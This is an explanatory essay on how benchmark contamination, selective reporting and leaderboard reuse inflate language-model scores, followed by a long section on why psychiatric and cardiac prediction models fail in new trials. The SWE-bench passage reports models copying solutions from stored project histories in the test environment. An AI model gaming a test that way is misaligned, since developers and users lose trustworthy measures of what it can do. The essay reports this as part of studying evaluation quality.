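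Large language models are trained on far more text than they could memorise. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 0.002 bits per token, so it cannot have memorised more than a tiny fraction of its training text. In their experiments with the largest datasets, from which they had removed duplicates, models completed passages from the training data hardly more often than passages they had never seen. These averages are weak evidence of whether a model has memorised a passage that appears in its training data hundreds of times, as a widely copied test question might.

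## Language models tested on old and new problems

Developers compare language models on public tests called benchmarks. A benchmark starts out as held-out data, but it can stop being held-out in two ways. Its questions and answers may enter the training data, which researchers call contamination, or developers may use its scores to choose among many models, which in effect turns it into a validation set.

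Contamination is hard to avoid because developers train on text from the whole web. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people soon copy a new benchmark into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, so a developer who leaves out the original may still train on a copy. Developers often delete training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but a reworded question can get past such a filter. Models are also most likely to memorise widely copied questions.

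### The luckiest of 27 equal models

Suppose a developer has 27 models, and each would get exactly 80 per cent right on an endless supply of questions. The developer gives all of them the same 1,000 questions. Luck makes their scores differ, with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 1.26 percentage points

If the models fail on different questions, the highest of 27 scores is on average about two standard deviations above the true level. The top model therefore scores about 82.5 per cent, and would probably fall back to about 80 on 1,000 new questions. With 100 questions the top score would be nearly 88 per cent, and with 10,000 it would be about 80.8.

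Developers usually see one model's test results before they build the next, which can inflate scores much faster than choosing once among finished models. For example, if the answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions are set by coin tosses, nobody can truly do better than 50 per cent. If someone submits 101 random answer sheets and learns only their scores, the best sheet will get about 54 per cent. But if they reverse every sheet that scored below half, then answer each question by a majority vote of the 101 sheets, the combined sheet will score about 60 per cent. After the reversals, each sheet agrees with the answer key slightly more than half the time, and the vote adds up these slight agreements.

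With two possible answers per question, the worst-case overfitting from reusing a test set grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of models tested and n the number of questions. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that it grows more slowly when each question has many possible answers. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) points out that cross-validation doesn't prevent the problem, because the analyst would still use the same data to choose a model and to judge it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning each one into a validation set after a round of use.

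### GSM8k and GSM1k

In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By June 2024 the top models solved more than 95 per cent of its test problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of how much of this success came from memory. The researchers commissioned a new set, GSM1k, and kept it private. It cost their employer, the data company Scale AI, about $180,000.

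Each writer saw three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new problem with that many steps, without help from a language model. Other people solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the team threw out every problem where the solver's answer differed from the intended one. After a further audit, 1,375 of the original 2,108 problems remained. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k, which left 1,205.

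People could hardly tell the two sets apart. Shown four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. The team also tested two models older than GSM8k and found little difference between their scores on the two sets, but one of them, GPT-2, solved less than 1 per cent of either set, too few to detect a difference in difficulty.

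The team ran 63 models on both sets, showing each model five worked examples from GSM8k's training problems. They repeated the comparison with worked examples from elsewhere. For each model family, the table gives the smallest and largest drop in score from GSM8k to GSM1k among its versions, in percentage points. A negative number means a higher score on the new problems.

| Model family | Versions tested | Fall, with GSM8k examples | Fall, with other examples |
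|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 3.5 to 8.0 | 2.2 to 5.8 |
| Xwin-Math | 3 | 3.4 to 6.4 | 0.5 to 4.2 |
| Phi | 6 | 1.1 to 6.3 | −0.5 to 5.0 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 1.1 to 6.2 | −3.4 to 2.3 |
| CodeLlama | 11 | −0.7 to 4.5 | −0.4 to 5.6 |
| Gemma | 4 | −0.1 to 4.3 | 0.0 to 3.6 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | −0.1 to 3.5 | −1.7 to 2.7 |
| Llama 2 | 3 | −1.1 to 2.5 | −1.3 to 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | −1.2 to 0.9 | −1.7 to −0.8 |
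| Claude | 4 | −2.2 to 0.9 | −2.4 to 0.6 |
| Gemini | 4 | −3.8 to 0.6 | −1.4 to 3.5 |

For a model that solves 80 per cent of both sets, chance alone produces differences of up to about three points, so many of these falls are weak evidence individually. A pattern across a family is more convincing. With the GSM8k examples, nine of the ten Mistral models and all six Phi models scored lower on the new problems. The GPT and Claude models did about equally well on both sets. The choice of worked examples also mattered a good deal. Most of the largest falls shrank with the second set of examples, but the fall for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5 points.

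To test whether the models whose scores fell had memorised GSM8k, the team measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8k test problems, since a model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. The rank correlation between this probability and the size of the fall was 0.36, a modest relationship with exceptions. Mixtral-8x22B assigned the problems the lowest probability of all the models and its instruction-tuned version assigned them the highest, yet their scores fell by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. The Llemma models assigned the problems a high probability and their scores hardly fell, although their published training data contain a few GSM8k problems.

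Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model with extra training in mathematics, scored 7.2 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, but it did not assign the GSM8k problems an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on each step of a solution, and Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that this feedback leaked the correct reasoning for GSM8k problems but not the problems themselves. They also suspect that some developers collected training data resembling the benchmark, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it.

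### The remade ImageNet test

GSM1k followed the example of an earlier study of image classifiers, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had competed on the old test images for almost ten years, often tuning their models on them directly, so overfitting from repeated use seemed likely.

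Accuracy fell on the new tests, by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet, a much older network, from 56.5 to 44.0. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the later models' lead grew. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test went with 1.1 additional points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. The lead should have shrunk if the later models had owed their progress to the particular images in the old test. Recht and colleagues note that this does not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score equally.

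They split the gap into three parts:

old score − new score = effect of adapting to the old test + difference in difficulty + sampling error

With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error could explain only about one point. The difficulty of the images had a large effect. The team had shown every candidate image to at least ten online workers and recorded the share who picked it as an example of its class. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points when the team matched these shares to those of the original test images, but rose by 2.1 points when it used the images that workers had picked most often. The labels were correct in both versions, and all the images came from the same website.

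Even the matched version was harder than intended. A share based on ten or so workers is partly luck, like a test score, so some images looked clearer than they were. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the shares again and corrected for this bias, which left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points in their comparison unexplained. Other evidence suggests that repeated use of a test does less harm in practice than the worst case allows. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study that used fresh test data from the organisers of about a hundred competitions on the data-science site Kaggle and found little overfitting.

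Extra difficulty probably doesn't explain why some models scored lower on GSM1k, since people found the new problems no harder than the old ones and the GPT and Claude models did about as well on both.

### Coding tests that OpenAI abandoned

Contamination has since become a practical problem for the companies that build the leading models. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from public software projects, in which a model must fix a real fault or add a feature. OpenAI released it in 2024 as a checked version of an older benchmark, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce the original programmers' fix, or exact details of the task description, for at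 least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

Faulty tasks made the contamination worse. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent), such as requiring a function name that was not in the description. Those 82 tasks make up 16 per cent of the benchmark. If a model can pass them only by knowing the original fixes, a model that doesn't know the fixes can score at most about 84 per cent. The best reported score was already 80.9 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning referred to a later release of the software, which contained the detail missing from the task description.

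OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July, citing faulty tasks rather than contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Scores on the public part had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and some of the faulty tests accept incomplete solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. These histories were in the test environment, so the models could find the solutions without having memorised them.

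Newer models may be more contaminated than older ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports a sharp rise in contamination within a month, including in base models, which have had only their initial training. On a test of tax law, *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) rated Gemini 3 Pro about 90 per cent contaminated and GPT-4.1 about 30 per cent. Gemini answered 94.9 per cent of one type of question correctly, compared with 85.7 per cent for GPT-4.1. But Gemini 3 Pro is the newer and more capable model, so these scores cannot show how much contamination helped. When the models instead had to translate each case into a logic program that worked out the answer, contamination and accuracy were only weakly related.

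### Choosing which scores to publish

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which members of the public compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private models there in March 2025, before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard let some companies test privately and publish only the score they preferred. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the same leaderboard.

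The team submitted two identical copies of one model to measure the effect of luck. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The margin of error on each score was about 20 points either way, so the standard error was roughly 10. By the earlier calculation, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high. Meta's models presumably differed in quality, and choosing a better one is legitimate, but the chosen model's score is still partly due to luck.

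Luck adds less to the winner's score when the models are more alike. If the scores of the 27 models in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.9, the winner's expected excess would shrink from 2.5 points to 0.8, because chance would mostly raise or lower all the scores together. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured the correlation for five fine-tuned versions of a small model. It was 0.90 across all questions pooled, but only 0.46 for the average of two benchmark scores, which is the kind of figure leaderboards rank by. One of the two benchmarks, GSM8k, has few questions, so its score varies more by chance and accounts for most of the differences in the average. At a correlation of 0.46, the expected excess in the 27-model example would be 1.9 points.

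Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even assuming its developer had tested only one version. So hidden selection is a smaller problem on that leaderboard than treating tiny differences as meaningful.

*GardenBench* (2026) notes that companies can also choose among benchmarks, publishing the tests on which a new model does well and leaving out the rest. Training can also favour a particular benchmark. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. The model improved at one kind of question without needing to memorise particular ones.

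### Fifty unpublished physics calculations

Even with contamination, the leading models can solve new problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 research calculations from physicists, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes, whose answers nobody had published. A typical one would take a world expert up to a day. Most of the answers are numbers that a model could not plausibly guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. Without web search it got 46, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 with or without it.

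Memorised answers cannot explain this result. Some of the physicists had used AI tools while preparing their solutions, so a few answers could have leaked. But a model repeating leaked answers would have repeated any mistakes in them. In several cases, Astra appeared to be wrong until the physicists found mistakes in their own solutions, and its answer matched the corrected one.

Memory did help in another way. Many of the problems adapt a calculation from a published paper, yet most agents did almost as well without web access. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised many formulas from the physics literature. A model still has to recognise when a formula needs changing. One problem moved a black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four. With web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used the published five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer.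 The original problem could not have exposed this error, because the formulas are correct in five dimensions.

### What a gap measures

The leading models of 2024 scored almost the same on GSM8k and GSM1k. Their developers may have kept GSM8k out of the training data, or the models may have been able to solve the new problems anyway. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not fall on GSM1k, and it seems unlikely that the company filtered the training data carefully for that model alone.

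A simple calculation shows how ability can hide contamination. Suppose a model can solve a share s of problems by itself, and has also memorised the answers to a random share m of the old ones. Memorising helps only with problems it would otherwise get wrong, so

old score − new score = m × (1 − s)

If m is 10 per cent, a model that can solve half the problems has a gap of 5 points. A model that can solve 93 per cent has memorised just as much, but its gap is only 0.7 points, which is too small to detect with 1,205 questions. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a capable model's training data were clean.

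If the two sets are equally hard, a gap larger than chance would produce shows that the old score overstates how well the model does on new problems of the same kind. It does not show that the model can only recall answers. Phi-2 scored 6.3 points lower on GSM1k but still solved half of the new problems, almost as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

Equal scores on GSM8k and GSM1k are reassuring only about similar problems, because GSM1k was deliberately written to match GSM8k in style and difficulty. That makes it closer to a fresh held-out sample than to external validation. A model that does equally well on both could still fail on school problems set by a different group of teachers.

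## Schizophrenia treatment models that failed in the next trial

A medical model usually faces a bigger change than the one from GSM8k to GSM1k, because it has to work in other hospitals, with different staff, patients and routines. External validation tests whether it does, using new patients. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* (Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds, in which the new patients come from the same source at a later date, from a different place, or from a different type of care, such as a general practice instead of a hospital.

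In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues cite estimates that up to 30 per cent of people in a first episode of schizophrenia, and more than half of those who have relapsed, do not improve enough on antipsychotic drugs. Doctors cannot tell in advance which patients will improve, so they try one drug after another. Chekroud and colleagues built models to predict this, then tested each one on patients from other trials.

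### Five trials and 217 predictors

The data came from five randomised trials funded by the drug company Janssen. Researchers can now reanalyse the data through an archive run from Yale University. Each trial compared an antipsychotic with a placebo, and all five used the same 30-item symptom scale. The trials enrolled 1,962 patients, aged 12 to 81, at 194 sites on four continents between 2004 and 2009. The analysis covered the 1,513 patients who had ratings at the start and after four weeks.

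| Trial | Patients | Average symptom score at the start | In remission at four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, first episode | 321 | 103.0 | 47.4% |
| Adults, chronic illness, trial 1 | 430 | 92.4 | 30.0% |
| Adults, chronic illness, trial 2 | 481 | 92.9 | 31.8% |
| Older adults | 99 | 91.1 | 24.2% |
| Teenagers | 182 | 90.0 | 31.9% |

Remission means that core symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations are mild or absent. To predict it, the models could use 217 variables from the start of each trial, including age, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, blood and urine tests, and whether the patient would get the drug or the placebo. Some variables combined a characteristic with the assigned treatment, so that the characteristic could affect the prediction differently for patients on the drug and on the placebo.

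The smallest trial had 99 patients, so an ordinary regression with 217 variables could have fitted every patient's outcome exactly. Chekroud and colleagues used the elastic net, a regression that combines the ridge and lasso penalties. They tried 400 combinations of penalty settings and kept the one that did best in ten-fold cross-validation, which they repeated ten times with different random splits.

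They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the proportion of remitting patients and the proportion of non-remitting patients that the model identified correctly. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because, among the older adults, a model that predicted "no remission" for everyone would be right 75.8 per cent of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as random guessing, because it would identify all of the patients who did not remit and none of those who did.

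### Four tests of the same method

| Model tested on | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients it was fitted to | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Left-out patients from the same trial (cross-validation) | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from another trial | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after fitting to the other four | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

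The third test has 20 results because Chekroud and colleagues applied each of the five models to the four other trials. The pattern was the same under three other definitions of improvement. It was also the same with random forests, which average many decision trees, although these overfitted their training patients far more.

Suppose that 34 per cent of a clinic's patients remit, as in the five trials together, and that a model is equally good at identifying those who will and those who won't. With a balanced accuracy of 0.72, its predictions of remission would be right 57 per cent of the time. With 0.60 they would be right 44 per cent of the time, and with 0.54 only 38 per cent, hardly better than the 34 per cent expected from picking patients at random.

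PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024) reported that the models "failed to break 50%" in other trials. This understates the results, which averaged 54 per cent and reached 61 at best. If the models had learned nothing that carried over, the 20 results should have averaged about 50. They had probably learned a trace of a real pattern, but it was too weak to be useful.

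### Overfitting and a change of setting

The fall from 0.72 to 0.60 measures overfitting to particular patients. Both figures come from the same trials, hospitals and procedures, and differ only in whether the model was trained on the patients it was tested on. A stronger penalty would have narrowed the gap, but Chekroud and colleagues had already chosen the penalties that worked best on patients left out of training.

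The fall from 0.60 to 0.54 has a different cause. Both tests used patients the models had not been trained on, but in the second test the patients also came from a different trial. Cross-validation within one trial could not have revealed this drop, because every left-out patient had been recruited and treated under the same rules as the rest. A score of 0.5 is chance, so the models lost more than half of their remaining advantage.

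Chekroud and colleagues chose the best of 400 penalty settings and reported its score on the same left-out patients they had used to choose it. The 0.60 is therefore probably a little too high, for the same reason as the top score among 27 equal language models, and overfitting may also explain part of the later fall. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the penalties inside each training portion and using the left-out patients only to measure the result.

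A change of setting does not always worsen predictions this much. *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* (2026) split one depression dataset in three ways. The typical prediction error was 5.31 to 5.40 points with a random split, 5.42 to 5.45 when the test patients came from a later period, and 5.49 to 5.60 when they came from other regions. The regional split raised the error by only about 4 per cent, but this was more than the difference between the best and worst modelling methods.

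### What a model cannot learn from one trial

Suppose that living with relatives helps patients recover, but only if the trial sends them home early. In percentage points, let

chance of remission = 30 + 5 × early + 10 × early × family

where "early" is 1 in a trial that sends patients home early and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 for a patient who lives with relatives. In a trial that sends everyone home early, the formula becomes

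chance of remission = 35 + 10 × family

An analyst with data from this trial can estimate the 35 per cent chance of remission for patients without relatives and the 10 points added for those with them, but cannot discover that both figures depend on early discharge, because no patient in the data stayed longer. In a trial that keeps everyone in hospital, the true chance is 30 per cent for all patients, but the model would predict 45 per cent for those with relatives and 35 for the others. Adjusting for the new trial's lower remission rate would correct the average prediction, but the model would still rank patients with relatives above the others, even though having relatives makes no difference in that trial.

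The 10-point difference is real in the first trial, and cross-validation within that trial would confirm it, so this model has not overfitted. Ten times as many patients from the same trial would reduce overfitting in a model that had it, but here they would only make the estimate of the difference more precise.

Combining trials lets discharge rules, drugs and recruitment vary within the data, which should help, but four trials provide only four examples of a setting, however many patients they contain. A regression with an intercept and three trial characteristics could fit four trial averages perfectly, and real trials differ in many more than three ways. If the analyst leaves out such characteristics, the model fits a compromise between the trials. In the example, combining equal numbers of patients from the two kinds of trial would give an average advantage of 5 points for living with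 relatives, which is wrong for both kinds.

### Why did even similar trials fail to predict each other?

Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. The patients may have differed too much from trial to trial, the trials may not have collected the right data or enough of it, or recovery may depend heavily on the circumstances of treatment.

Chekroud and colleagues found little evidence that models built on one trial could predict outcomes in another, even between the most similar trials. If differences between patients were the main problem, models should have done well when the trials were alike. The results hint at this, since all three successes among the 20 tests came from the six pairings of the first-episode trial and the two chronic-illness trials. The other 14 pairings involved teenagers or older adults. But the first-episode and chronic-illness trials were also the largest,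 which gave the models more patients to learn from and made a small effect easier to detect. The pattern also did not hold consistently under other definitions of improvement.

Missing information would explain why the models were weak even within their own trials, where only three of the five beat chance. The trials recorded nothing about patients' social circumstances, which had helped predict recovery from a first episode of psychosis in earlier research. A shortage of patients is a less convincing explanation. The models fitted to four trials used data from 1,032 to 1,414 patients, compared with 99 to 481 for the single-trial models, but did no better in a new trial. Many more patients might still help, and mixing different trials could have cancelled out some of the benefit of the larger samples.

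Differences in circumstances fit the failure between similar trials best, because two trials can match in every recorded respect and still differ in how they recruited or treated people. This explanation is also the hardest to test, since unrecorded differences could account for almost any failure. Large companies and research contractors ran these trials under careful controls, which should have kept such differences small, whereas ordinary hospitals vary more. The five trials cannot show how much of the failure came from circumstances and how much from missing patient information.

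### Models that worked elsewhere

Two of Chekroud's co-authors, Alkomiet Hasan and Nikolaos Koutsouleris, later took part in a more successful study. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (Coutts, Mena and colleagues, 2025) used nested cross-validation and data from two very different trials. One followed 594 people with established schizophrenia (average age 41). The other followed 323 people in Europe with a first episode of psychosis (average age 26). After three months, 31 per cent of the first group and 68 per cent of the second were in remission.

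The model from the established-illness trial predicted remission with a balanced accuracy of 69.0 per cent in its own trial and 63.5 per cent in the other. The first-episode model's balanced accuracy was 62.4 per cent in its own trial and 65.7 per cent in the other. So models can transfer between quite different groups of patients, which counts against the idea that such differences alone made Chekroud's models fail.

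Starting severity may explain part of the contrast. Patients who begin with mild symptoms are already close to remission, and starting scores varied more widely in these two trials, with standard deviations of 18 and 20 points, compared with 9 to 14 in Chekroud's five. When Coutts and colleagues divided the established-illness patients into quarters by starting severity, that model's balanced accuracy was 50 to 62 per cent within each quarter, compared with 69 overall. Much of its success therefore seems to have come from differences in how ill patients were at the start, though it had some further predictive value in the middle quarters. Neither model could predict in the other trial who would improve by at least 25 per cent, which is closer to what a doctor choosing a drug needs to know.

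*Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression* (Zhukovsky, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) compared two depression trials, a Canadian one of escitalopram and an American one of sertraline, a similar drug. A model that used just six facts about each patient, such as age, employment and severity of depression, scored 59 to 61 per cent. A model that added brain scans and was built on the Canadian patients scored 63 and 65 per cent in two groups of American patients.

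Their highest result, 71 per cent, is weaker evidence because the model was built and tested on two groups from the same American trial. The model built on the American trial scored 64 per cent on the Canadian one, but the researchers had used the Canadian patients to select the brain measurements, the same kind of leak as in the example of the 1,000 genes. In models that used no scans, adding how much patients had improved after two weeks of treatment raised the scores to between 66 and 69 per cent.

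Zhukovsky and colleagues think their models did better than Chekroud's partly because the two trials had similar patients. But predicting who will recover is different from predicting whom the drug will help. The simple Canadian model did about as well for Americans on a placebo (59 per cent) as for those on sertraline.

Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025) give the most extensive reply in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*. They fitted a model to 366 hospital patients with depression, reduced its 76 variables to five, and tested it on nine other groups totalling more than 2,600 people. The five variables were two personality traits, general functioning, physical complaints and emotional abuse in childhood. The correlation between predicted and actual severity averaged 0.60 and was never below 0.48.

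That shows differences between clinics need not ruin a psychiatric model. But this model mainly estimated how depressed people were at the time, which a questionnaire can measure directly. When Richter and colleagues used it to predict severity after treatment, the correlation fell to 0.50 overall, and to 0.20 at an outpatient clinic where treatment lasted 20 months on average. They warn against treating the model as ready for clinical decisions.

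Other results are mixed. *Structural imaging predictors of ketamine response in treatment-resistant depression* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 60.0 per cent in patients from other sites, which was better than chance. *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis* (2025) reviewed four studies that tested their models on outside data, and performance fell in all of them. One model's accuracy fell by only 2.3 per cent, while another's balanced accuracy fell from 78.9 per cent to 59.3.

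Burghoorn and colleagues found 28 external validation studies of treatment outcomes in psychiatry, published up to November 2021. They combined results from 21 of them, mostly using a measure of how often a model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. The average was 0.72, where 0.5 is chance, but the expected range for a new study was 0.46 to 0.89, from slightly worse than chance to very good. The average is probably too high, because the reviewers used the best model for each outcome. Many models are never externally validated. *Multimodal AI-based systems in major depressive disorder* (2026), a review of depression models, included three studies of long-term outcomes, none of which had used independent data.

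### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

A model can predict one thing well at new sites and another badly. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) tested a system on each of eight research centres after training it on the other seven. One part ranked patients by how soon an event in their illness would occur, and put 90 to 97 per cent of pairs in the right order at every centre. Another part, which estimated the starting point of each patient's decline, explained 62 per cent of the variation at one centre and 3 per cent at another.

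Data from several sites can also make a model look better than it is. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) examined models that detect Parkinson's disease from the way people walk. No participant appeared in both the training and the test data. But 98 of the 133 participants came from sites where everyone had the same diagnosis, and it was possible to tell a person's site from their walking measurements, so a model could score well by recognising the site.

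The researchers checked this by randomly shuffling the diagnoses of the 35 participants at the only site that had people both with and without the disease. Most of the apparent accuracy across the whole dataset remained. At that site alone, with the correct diagnoses, the model put about 67 per cent of pairs in the right order, but with so few people the researchers could not rule out chance.

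## Heart attack models that disagree about the same patient

The schizophrenia models did worse on patients from a different trial. But even within one trial, a model can change greatly depending on which patients are sampled. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) shows this with data from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks. Of the 40,830 patients, 2,851 (7 per cent) died within 30 days. The researchers predicted these deaths from age, sex, systolic blood pressure, high blood pressure, abnormally low blood pressure, a fast heartbeat, an earlier heart attack and a warning sign on the electrocardiogram.

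They used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the predictors into a risk between 0 and 1, and added a lasso penalty. They fitted one model to all the patients and another to a random sample of 500, of whom 35 died. That sample is small, but larger than any of the single trials behind the schizophrenia models. The small-sample model looked slightly better on a standard score called the c-statistic, with 0.82 against 0.80.

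### Refitting the model 500 times

The best way to find out how much a model depends on its sample would be to collect many more samples of the same size. The bootstrap imitates this using only the original sample:

1. Fit the model to the original patients and record the risk it gives each of them.
2. Draw the same number of patients at random from the original data, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
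3. Fit a new model to this resample, repeating every step of the original procedure, including the choice of penalty.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every patient in the original data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.
6. For each patient, compare the new predictions with the original one.

A resample of 500 contains only about 316 different patients, and the number of deaths in it usually falls between 24 and 46. The number of patients with a rare characteristic varies even more. Suppose ten of the 500 patients had very low blood pressure and three of them died. About one resample in 20 would include none of those three deaths, and low blood pressure could look harmless in a model fitted to it. Other resamples would include six or more copies of those deaths, which would make low blood pressure look far too dangerous. With all 40,830 patients, this kind of chance variation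 matters much less.

Riley and colleagues refitted each model 500 times:

| | All 40,830 patients | Sample of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2,851 | 35 |
| c-statistic of the original model | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| New predictions for a patient originally given a risk of 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.25 | about 0 to 0.8 |
| Average change in predicted risk, all patients | 0.0028 | 0.023 |
| Average change for the least stable patient | 0.027 | 0.14 |

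The range from 0 to 0.8 includes the most extreme of the 500 models, and most predictions moved far less. Still, an average change of 0.023 is a third of the overall death rate. A later article, *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025), used 10,000 resamples and left out the most extreme 5 per cent of predictions. One patient with an original risk of 0.24 still had a range of about 0.08 to 0.58.

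If the original sample represents the wider population badly, the bootstrap resamples will too, and they may understate the instability. In a very small sample, one unusual patient drawn several times can also distort the results.

### Why the c-statistic hardly moved

The c-statistic is the proportion of all possible pairs of one patient who died and one who survived in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The sample of 500 contains 35 × 465 = 16,275 such pairs. When Riley and colleagues tested the refitted models on these 500 patients, 95 per cent of the c-statistics fell between 0.77 and 0.82.

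The c-statistic is this stable partly because it depends only on the order of the predictions. If a refitted model doubles every patient's predicted odds of dying, a predicted risk of 0.2 rises to 0.33 and one of 0.5 rises to 0.67. The patients stay in the same order, so the c-statistic doesn't change.

The c-statistic also averages over 16,275 pairs. Each survivor belongs to only 35 of them, so moving one survivor from the lowest predicted risk to the highest would lower the c-statistic by at most about 0.002. When many patients move at once, some pairs go from the wrong order to the right one and others from right to wrong, so the changes largely cancel out.

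The small model's apparent lead of 0.02 means little, because with only 35 deaths the standard error of its c-statistic is between 0.04 and 0.05. Each model was also scored on the same patients used to fit it, which usually inflates the score more when the sample is small. Testing on held-out patients would remove that advantage but would not reveal the instability, because the c-statistic would still summarize all the patients together.

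Some aggregate measures do show signs of this disagreement. Calibration compares predicted risks with actual death rates, for example by checking whether about 20 per cent of the patients given a risk of 0.2 died. The calibration curves of the refitted small-sample models differed widely, while those from the full data almost coincided.

### Four levels of stability

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, distinguish four levels at which predictions can be stable. They simulated a population in which half the people have some outcome, and one real predictor determines each person's risk. They then drew 1,000 samples, fitted a lasso model to each using the real predictor and ten columns of random numbers, and applied every model to the same 100,000 people. These are the results with samples of 100:

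| Level | What they compared across models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Population average | Mean predicted risk (truth 0.5) | 0.42 to 0.58 in 95% of models |
| Distribution | Spread of predicted risks across the population | Noticeably different shapes |
| Subgroup | Mean predicted risk among people with low values of the real predictor | Mostly 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Individual | Predicted risk for one person whose true risk is about 0.5 | 0.14 to 0.85 |

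Estimating the population average is easiest because errors for different people cancel out. A prediction for one person has no other errors to offset its own, and it depends on all the model's weights at once. With samples of 385, enough to estimate the average risk to within 0.05, the first two levels were fairly stable but individual predictions varied widely. With samples of 5,000, the predictions for a person with a true risk of 0.5 stayed within about 0.1 of that value.

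Riley and Collins consider stability at the first two levels the bare minimum, and argue that a model used to guide individual treatment should also be stable at the other two. But stability alone is not enough, because a model that used the death rate in its sample as every patient's predicted risk would be very stable but would underfit, like the flat line through the five readings.

### Why penalties did not cure the problem

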